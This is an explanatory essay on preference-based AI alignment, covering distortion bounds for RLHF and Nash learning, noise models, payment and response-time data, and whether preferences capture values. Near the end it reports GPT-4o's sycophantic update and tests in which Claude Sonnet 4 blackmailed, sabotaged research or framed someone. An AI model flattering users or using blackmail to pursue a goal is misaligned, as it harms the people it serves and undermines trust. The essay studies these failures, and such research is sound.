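Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest welfare that any allowed model could achieve by the welfare of the model that a method produces from unlimited data, and take the largest value over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half the highest possible welfare.

Their model of choice is the one used earlier for maximal lotteries, in which values lie between 0 and 1 and a person chooses y over z with logistic probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))). They write η as β, but this β is not the weight on the KL penalty. With a higher η, people more reliably choose the response they value more. The divided population fits this model with η = 6 if the majority values y at 0.5 and z at 0, and the minority values y at 0 and z at 1. Giving y then produces welfare of 0.31, while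 giving z would produce 0.37, a ratio of 1.18.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

and that Nash learning achieves exactly this. For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number, alongside the lower bound of about η mentioned earlier.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
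|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues regard 2.34 as quite a reasonable guarantee for the worst case.

No method can do better, because comparisons in some populations contain no useful information. For example, with η = 4.6, suppose 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every response beats every other exactly half the time, so a method can find the special one only by luck. Yet the special response has a welfare of 0.187 and the others 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. Making the majority's values even smaller raises the ratio to 2.34.

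If each person makes several comparisons, a method might use patterns in individuals' answers to find the special response. The bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that rarely selects a response that loses to every other response head to head.

The proof of Nash learning's guarantee is short:

1. Nash learning's model wins at least half the time against any allowed model, including the one with the highest welfare.
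2. For one person and any two responses, P(y beats z) − ½ is at most (η/4) × u(y) − (σ(η) − ½) × u(z). This is because the logistic curve, between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line joining its ends.
3. Let y come from Nash learning's model and z from the best model, and average over people and responses. By step 1, the left side is at least zero. The best model's welfare is therefore at most (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times that of Nash learning's model, and this is the formula above.

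The guarantee holds for any reference model, any limit on divergence and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair sometimes occurs. RLHF has no comparable guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η when divergence is limited.

The bad case for RLHF is a welfare version of the earlier example, in which comparisons from strong models misled the training of a weaker one. Let η be 4.6, and suppose the strong models give c 99% of the time, and a and b 0.5% each. Four per cent of people value b at 1, and a and c at 0. The other 96% value c at 1, a at 0.217 and b at 0. Then b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6%, so b gets a higher score than a. If the weaker model can't produce c, RLHF pushes it towards always giving b, which gives welfare of 0.04. Always giving a would achieve 0.21, about five times as much. With η = 10, a similar case produces a 500-fold loss,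 but only if a and b each make up about one in 25,000 of the strong models' responses.

If the experimenter doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any η. The same results apply to DPO, because Gölz and colleagues assume perfect optimisation and full flexibility, and under those assumptions DPO has the same target as RLHF. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

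All these guarantees rely on people choosing almost at random between responses of nearly equal value. The spelling mistake breaks this assumption, because the corrected response is worth only slightly more but wins nearly every comparison. As choices approach perfect reliability, η grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

### Less extreme populations

A distortion bound describes the worst-case population, and welfare can be much higher when people broadly agree. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a bound that depends on how much people disagree. They measure disagreement as the difference between the welfare people would get if each received their own favourite response and the welfare of the best single model. With unlimited data, Nash learning loses at most this difference multiplied by one less than the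 optimal distortion.

Suppose η is 4.6, the best single model has welfare of 0.75, and giving everyone their own favourite would achieve 0.80. Nash learning then achieves at least 0.75 − 1.34 × 0.05 = 0.68, whereas the worst-case bound guarantees only 0.32. If nearly everyone has the same favourite and the model is allowed to give it, Nash learning does almost as well as the best single model.

Brodkey and colleagues also tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. For the group that fared worst, the ratio of the best possible welfare to Nash learning's averaged 1.28. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced that ratio to 1.08.

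Some evidence suggests that maximising the plain win rate also does well in typical cases. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites a result by Marcus Pivato that the Borda count is highly likely to select the option with the highest welfare under various distributions of people's values. This result is about electing one option from a list, so it doesn't cover the problems that arise when a model has to stay close to a reference model.

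Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, looked for large losses in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' responses. They studied a rule that answers each query by picking a person at random and following that person's choice. They proved that RLHF has the same effect on welfare as this rule if people's choices are perfectly reliable, their values depend linearly on known features of the responses, and each person labels the same share of every query's comparisons.

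In theory, this rule's distortion has no limit, because a small group may care intensely about something that a large majority weakly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern generally didn't arise in their datasets, and that the rule lost only a limited fraction of the possible welfare.

However, they estimated how strongly each person felt by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices. If choice frequencies are a poor guide to importance, as Whitfill and Slocum argue, these estimates could miss the intense minority preferences that cause the largest losses.

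## What further data or assumptions would reveal more?

A developer can learn more about how strongly judges prefer one response to another by making an assumption about how they choose, or by asking them for more than a single verdict. An assumption requires no extra data, but ordinary comparisons often can't test it. Extra questions take judges' time, and most recover only part of the missing information.

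### Assumed noise

In the three-response example, Bradley–Terry turns win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 into score gaps of 2.20 and 0.41, so a's lead over b is 5.4 times b's lead over c. That ratio comes from the logistic curve, because the judge was not asked how much better a was.

A different assumption about noise gives a different ratio. Suppose the judge's opinion of a response varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average r and spread s, and that some responses have a wider spread than others. The judge picks whichever response seems better at the time, so

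P(a beats b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both of the bell-curve fits below reproduce the judge's probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.931. The last column shows how often a model that mixes a and c must give a to be as good as always giving b.

| Fit | Spread of a, b and c | a's lead over b | b's lead over c | Share of a needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
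| Bell curve 1 | 0.01, 1, 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Bell curve 2 | 1, 0.40, 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Bradley–Terry | Equal | 2.20 | 0.41 | 16% |

Under the second fit, a model that gives c 90% of the time and a otherwise is better than one that always gives b, but it is worse under the other two fits.

With more responses, the probabilities narrow the range of possible fits, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that more than one fit always remains. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is under Bradley–Terry, and multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Because each comparison concerns a single prompt, the multiplier could differ between prompts, and then the data wouldn't show which prompts matter more.

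Fang and colleagues propose adding two yes-or-no judgements of each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. With these thresholds set at 0 and 1, a response that passes them 84% and 16% of the time has an average score of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. One that passes them 60% and 40% of the time has the same average but a spread of nearly 2. The two pass rates are always enough to calculate the average and the spread, provided that the scores follow a bell curve and the thresholds mean the same thing for every response. In their experiments, existing reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so the reported improvements don't show how consistently people would apply such thresholds.

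Without any assumption about noise, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that a person may choose the response they value less on average more often than not. Suppose x seems better than y by 1 on 60% of occasions, and worse by 4 on the other 40%. The person picks x 60% of the time, although y is better by 1 on average.

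### Repeated questions and abstentions

Judges may split evenly between two responses for at least three reasons: every judge chooses at random, half always prefer one response and half the other, or none has a preference but the form forces them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off, anonymous, forced choices can't distinguish these cases, but asking two further questions can.

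| Explanation of a 50:50 split | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees | Judges who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same judges twice would identify groups with opposing preferences, and letting judges abstain would identify those with no preference. Both are needed when the population includes both kinds of judge. For example, when 60% of choices favour one response, as many as 80% of judges might have no preference and be choosing at random.

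Repeats would also distinguish the two populations from the previous section that both chose y 60% of the time. A person asked twice would contradict themselves 48% of the time in the uniform population, where everyone slightly favours y, and 6% of the time in the divided population. This still wouldn't show which response gives higher welfare. If 61% of people valued y more by 3 and 39% valued z more by 3, y would again win 60% of the time and people would contradict themselves 9% of the time, but y would now be the better choice. Telling 9% from 6% would take several hundred repeats of this comparison.

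Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. Their simulations used at most 64 repeats per comparison, though their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 for a single comparison at the same accuracy. The method also assumes that judges decide afresh when they see a comparison again. A judge who remembers the first choice and repeats it will look like someone with a fixed preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduced this risk with a three-day gap, but its data can't be used to compare different judges, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

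Abstentions matter if *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) is right that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. But a judge may abstain because the responses are equally good, because both are bad, or to save effort, and Saravanan and colleagues count all these abstentions together.

### Panels with one judge of each type

A developer who knows what types of people there are can form panels with one person of each type and ask each panel to judge the same pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that the judgments of the unanimous panels reveal people's average values if each type follows Bradley–Terry and the types are equally common.

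In an example with three equally common types of judge, two types value y more than z by 2, and the third values z more than y by 5. Individual judges choose y 59% of the time, but z is better on average by one third. A panel with one judge of each type unanimously chooses y with probability 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.0067 = 0.0052, and z with probability 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.9933 = 0.0141. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is −1, the sum of the three gaps in value between y and z. Dividing it by three gives the average gap exactly.

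The drawback is that the method ignores the 98% of panels in this example that disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably produces the right model must also ignore such panels. A developer can avoid discarding this data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

Even if the types are unknown, two labels from the same person help to estimate how much tastes vary. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct the DPO loss. The correction is approximate and is least reliable when tastes vary widely, which is when it is most needed.

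All these methods measure a person's strength of feeling by how consistently they choose. Someone who reads carelessly will seem to care less than someone who reads attentively, even if both care equally.

### Symmetric tastes

If tastes are symmetric in the sense described earlier, the majority always favours the response with the higher average value. *The Sign Estimator* therefore proposes fitting a scoring function to agree with as many recorded choices as possible, whereas an ordinary reward model is fitted to match the choice frequencies.

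This matters when one scoring function must cover many pairs. Suppose each person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features. When the feature differences follow a bell curve, *The Sign Estimator* shows that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers a distorted average of people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are. People who feel strongly choose predictably, so they have little influence. With symmetric tastes and sufficiently varied pairs, the sign estimator recovers the true average weights, up to an overall scale. Those weights are enough to compare the sizes of gaps in average value between responses, but only because we assumed value is a weighted sum.

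The researchers tested this on 200 simulated people, each a language model imitating someone who had answered about 500 interview questions. The simulated people compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights (90° would mean no relationship) was 63° for the ordinary fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from about 12% to 8%. The researchers hadn't made the simulated tastes symmetric, so the method can work with some asymmetry.

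It would still fail on the divided population. Halving its error would also take about eight times as many comparisons, whereas most statistical methods need four times as many.

### Choices among three

Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether people who like one response tend to like another. Suppose a and a′ are two formal answers to a prompt, and c is a casual one. In one population, half the people want a formal answer and don't mind which, and the other half want the casual one. In another, people's opinions of the three answers are unrelated and equally favourable on average. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations. But if people pick the best of all three, the first population chooses a 25% of the time, a′ 25% and c 50%, while the second chooses each a third of the time.

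In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for populations whose values follow a joint normal distribution. For any such population with at least three responses, infinitely many other populations would produce the same pairwise data. Choices from every set of three responses identify the average values and the correlations, except for the zero point and unit.

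The proof recovers the share of people who hold each complete ranking. If someone prefers a′ to c, then either a′ is their favourite of the three or they rank a first, a′ second and c third. The share who hold that last ranking is therefore the share who prefer a′ to c minus the share who pick a′ when offered all three. It is 25% in the first population and 17% in the second.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for asking people to choose among three responses when a population contains hidden types of user. Correlations are most useful for personalisation, because they let a developer predict that someone who chose a over c would like a′. However, people have more to read, and the method assumes a joint bell curve, which is symmetric and so excludes the divided population.

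### Stated strength

The most direct way to learn how much better one response is than another is to ask labellers. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The labellers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. One of the larger amounts was for replacing a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?".

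Ordinal comparisons can't always find a developer's favourite model, but Theorem 4.2 says that payments can:

1. If the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, the developer ranks models by their average value, for some value r(x, y) of each response to each prompt.
2. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer, the amount they would pay to replace y with y′ is r(x, y′) − r(x, y).
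3. Fitting scores to the payments for all pairs therefore recovers r, except for a constant on each prompt.
4. The constants don't affect the ranking, because every model's probabilities on a prompt add up to one.

Maximising the fitted scores then selects the best feasible model, whatever the developer's preferences and whichever models are feasible.

To test whether choices already contain this information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version of DPO that fits the implicit reward gap to the payment. On held-out pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower. Some of this difference may come from units, since ordinary DPO does not train its reward gaps to match the payment scale.

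They then compared the two methods in three training experiments. In the small experiment described earlier, where labellers could judge whole models, the methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 92% of those cases, the payment-trained version chose a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative, while DPO did so in 33%. A larger experiment used a reward model in place of people, and training on its exact score gaps produced a 50% higher average score than training on its choices. This is close to a best case, because the gaps contained no human error and the same reward model did the scoring.

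The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
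| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments reduced accuracy on style but slightly improved it on substance, as the theory predicts. Both models lost to GPT-4 nearly every time.

Money is a questionable measure of value. The labellers only stated what they would pay, and people often overstate this when no money changes hands. A dollar is also worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum address this by dividing each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this by proving that it never changes how one person ranks models, but it can change which model has the highest average across several people. If Ben offers ten times as much as Ann for every improvement, he may be richer, or he may have more at stake. Dividing is right only if the difference comes from wealth, and the amounts don't show whether it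 does. Whitfill and Slocum say they want to recover one developer's preferences, not combine many people's, so the objection is more serious for anyone using their method to measure welfare.

### Ratings and response times

Many datasets record how strong a preference is, with labels such as "slightly better" or "much better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether such labels contain information, using the public dataset HelpSteer3. When several annotators agreed on the better response, another annotator was more likely to agree if the stated preference was stronger. This doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal, so treating "much better" as three times "slightly better" would be a guess.

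*ResponseRank* avoids the guess by using only the order of the strengths. This can be enough to recover values up to a choice of zero and unit. If a person prefers a to b and b to c, asking which preference is stronger distinguishes values of 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c from values of 1, 0.1 and 0. With enough responses in between, such questions can locate each value as precisely as we like by repeatedly finding midpoints.

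Numerical ratings can also speed up training. Large gaps in value between responses are hard to learn from choices, because a response that wins 99% of the time looks much like one that wins 99.9% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* proves that accurate ratings remove a term in DPO's error bound that grows exponentially with the range of values, and that moderate errors in the ratings do little harm. But GPT-4 produced the ratings in one widely used ratings dataset, so a model trained on them learns the gaps in GPT-4's ratings.

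Response times can reveal how strong a preference is without an extra question, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of decision-making that reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. Under this model, times are most informative when people almost always choose the better response. For example, doubling the score gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the better response only from 95.3% to 99.8%, but it cuts the average decision time by 45%.

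Response times can also replace assumptions about noise. In the example where a person chose x 60% of the time but valued y more on average, the choices of y would be unusually fast, because y seemed much better on those occasions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if the choices of y are not too fast. When x wins 60% of the time, this means that the share of y choices made within any given time is at most 1.5 times the share of x choices made within it. The result assumes no particular shape of noise, only that larger perceived differences in value lead to faster choices.

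That may hold for choosing between snacks, but the time someone spends comparing two long responses depends mostly on how long they take to read. *ResponseRank* compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same annotator. It did well with simulated times, but found that response times were not a useful signal on a real dataset of language-model responses.

### Is the result still a win rate?

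Repeats and abstentions let a developer calculate more informative win rates, such as one for each camp or one that leaves out judges with no preference. Choices among three responses make a new score possible, which is how often people pick the model's response over two opponents drawn from the anchor. This score doesn't follow the mixture rule for anchors. In the population with unrelated opinions, c scores 50% if both opponents are a, and 50% if both are a′. If each opponent is equally likely to be a or a′, c's score falls to 42%, because c sometimes faces a and a′ together.

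Average payment, the average amount people would pay to have the model's response instead of the anchor's, is closer to a win rate because it obeys the mixture rule. The first three steps of Zhang and Ranganath's proof show that any evaluation obeying this rule is an average of some number over prompts, responses and opponents. Preference-consistency requires that number to be h(P). The amount people would pay isn't h(P), because two improvements can win equally often and be worth very different amounts. Average payment would be a logit-win rate only if Bradley–Terry held on every prompt with the same scale. This is consistent with Proposition 3.3, which covers only evaluations based on preference data alone.

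As with RLHF's scores, changing the anchor shifts every model's average payment by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the models.

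## Would a perfect measure of preference be a measure of values?

A perfect measure of preference would not necessarily be a measure of values. A developer who knew which of any two responses each person prefers, and by how much, would still have only a ranking of options. A value, such as honesty or health, is something a person thinks worth caring about and can give as a reason for ranking the options that way. Preferences and values can differ in several ways, though someone who defends preferences has a reply in each case.

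### Persuasive mistakes

Judges compare texts, but they usually care about something beyond the text. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take wants to get well, and prefers one answer to another because of what they believe about the medicine. If that belief is false, they can strongly and sincerely prefer the answer that harms them.

Suppose response a gives the right dose and admits some uncertainty, while response b confidently gives a wrong one. Judges who look up the dose prefer a with probability 0.95, and judges who don't look it up prefer a with probability 0.3. If one judge in five looks it up, then

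P(a beats b) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.43

and maximising win rate favours the wrong dose. Response a wins a majority only if more than about 31% of judges check. Asking what each judge would pay doesn't help, because the judges who believe b would honestly pay to get it.

If every judge had the reference book, their choices would still define a preference function, and a model trained on it would give the right dose. But the old data don't identify this new preference function, since many mixtures of informed and uninformed judges would produce the same 0.43. Informing the judges also gets harder as responses get harder to check. Looking up a dose takes a minute, but checking a large program could take weeks.

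### Second thoughts

A person can also know all the relevant facts and still choose something they later reject. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If the user compares a furious draft with a calm one and picks the furious one, the record of that choice is accurate even if the user regrets it the next day.

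*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many such departures are systematic. For example, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they misjudge high and low probabilities. More data would average out random mistakes, but not these systematic ones.

Choices alone don't show whether someone prefers what they chose or chose it by mistake. The logistic formula used earlier depends only on η, the reliability of a person's choices, multiplied by the gap in value. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. So someone who picks a over b 90% of the time might value a more and usually choose well, or value b more and usually choose badly. The data fit both explanations equally well, even though the second is absurd. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring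 simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one either.

They suggest assuming that people's errors come from limited time and attention, which would justify giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. This is an assumption about judges, like the ones about noise in the previous section.

When people change their minds, it isn't obvious which answer should count. A defender of preferences can say that second thoughts are preferences too, so the developer should ask again later. But participants in the memory study often changed their verdicts after three days, and nothing in the records shows that the later verdicts were wiser. People can also talk themselves out of a sound first reaction.

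A developer who predicts what people would conclude on reflection risks overruling them. The passage Mowshowitz quotes criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to the passage, the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but should not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made.

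### Reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Honesty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, because someone who applies them to an option describes it as well as approving of it. They argue that developers need to know why people prefer what they do in order to predict what those people would endorse in new situations.

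Suppose two judges both prefer a short, candid answer to a long, overconfident one, the first because it is short and the second because it is candid. They would disagree when choosing between a short, overconfident answer and a long, candid one. This is a serious problem for real datasets, which cover few of the possible pairs, but not for a perfect measure of preference, which would already include both judges' choices on the second pair. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *The Inversion Problem*, that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behaviour.

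A harder problem is that some values may have no common scale. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If the person thought they were equally good, an extra $100 would be enough reason to move, but someone torn between freedom and security could remain just as torn. Scores can't represent this, because two options would need equal scores for neither to be better, and any increase to one score would then make that option better.

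People do choose in the end, and a model has to give some response, but the choice may reflect the need to choose rather than a judgement that one option is better. In the account of decisions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, people assess the options under each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide, but comparison data record only the decision.

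People also have obligations that don't depend on what the person in front of them prefers. A student may prefer a tutor who writes their essays, but a tutor's job is to teach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

Such an agreement can also be described as a preference, since parents and teachers may prefer tutors who teach, and so may the student when thinking about education in general. But these preferences are about rules for tutors, so a perfect record of the student's choices between two responses wouldn't contain them.

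### Informed preference as the standard

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, the examples of the persuasive mistake and the angry email show only that values differ from uninformed or hasty preferences.

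Some philosophers go further and hold that what is good for a person is getting what they would prefer under such conditions. They argue that it would be strange to call something good for a person who understood it completely and still didn't want it. Critics ask why information and calm should improve a preference unless there is something for it to get right. Harsanyi also excluded malicious and envious preferences when adding up social welfare, which requires a moral standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

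A more modest claim is that informed preference is the best available evidence of value, whatever value is. This is hard to deny, because anyone who proposes a different standard has to defend it with judgements that thoughtful people would accept. But the claim doesn't justify relying on ordinary comparison data, because a win rate based on hurried judges who haven't checked the facts measures their actual preferences, which defenders of informed preference also consider an unreliable guide to value.

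### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after completing the release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

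The tests before release mostly looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. In trials of this kind, OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

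So users' approval favoured a model that its developer soon judged bad for them. The case is weaker evidence about training on comparisons, because a thumbs-up rates a single response. OpenAI also changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no figures for the side-by-side results.

A defender of informed preference could even cite the case as support. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This replaces one measure of what users like with another. It would work if users eventually tire of flattery, but it wouldn't protect people who are harmed by flattery and never stop enjoying it.

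### What people ask for in their own words

A developer can also ask people directly what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences telling an AI system how it should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%.

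People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Another 18% of all respondents opposed AI that was biased or tried to influence users' opinions.

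Some of the requests concern how a model arrives at its answer. One respondent wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". A lucky guess and an answer based on knowledge can be the same text, and nobody can prefer a text to an identical one. Even a perfect measure of people's preferences between texts would therefore miss part of this request.

Many respondents attached conditions, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far in saying that binary comparisons can't capture such distinctions. Each preference record includes the prompt, so a dataset with enough prompts that do and don't request abusive language could show judges' preferences changing with the request. But the model would have to infer the rule, because the records wouldn't state it.

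They also argue that models' persistent false statements suggest current methods fail to identify what people want. Another explanation is that developers know people want accuracy but can't yet train models to be accurate.

The answers have weaknesses too. They averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. The question invited people to mention different contexts, and two people who sorted the same sample of answers into values agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). What people say also isn't necessarily closer to their values than what they choose. Someone might ask for blunt criticism and then consistently prefer praise, and neither the request nor the choices alone would show which reflects what they care about.

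### Adding written principles

Developers now supplement comparisons with documents that state principles directly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its model Claude to behave, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include.

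Such documents can contain reasons and obligations that a ranking leaves out. They can also assign roles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

But naming values doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The company also writes the document itself, and although it has invited the public to say where they disagree, this falls well short of the negotiated agreement Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

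The best evidence that written principles help in training comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

| Additional training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
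|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar situations | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The explanations evidently mattered, since the second and third rows show the same good behaviour. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk, so they differed greatly from the tests. Even so, they worked as well as a set of test-like examples about 28 times as large, and did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. This supports the idea that reasons carry over to new situations better than verdicts do.

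Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked less well than keeping examples of good behaviour. They think the preference model's scores were unreliable in these particular situations, so the result may not show that principles work better than preferences. Most of the data for this part of Claude's training had come from ordinary chat, without the tools that the tests involved. More comparisons from situations like those in the tests might have fixed the problem.

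In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even without examples of the model's own behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations, that they don't fully understand why the documents work, and that these methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

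These experiments measure how well a model absorbs standards that Anthropic chose, not whether people share them. OpenAI's test suite has the same limit, because Guo and Wolfe (2026) designed it to measure how well models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

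Researchers at OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, and found that the two sets of rankings mostly agreed when the model was GPT-5. But the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so that training, rather than the written principles, may explain part of the agreement.
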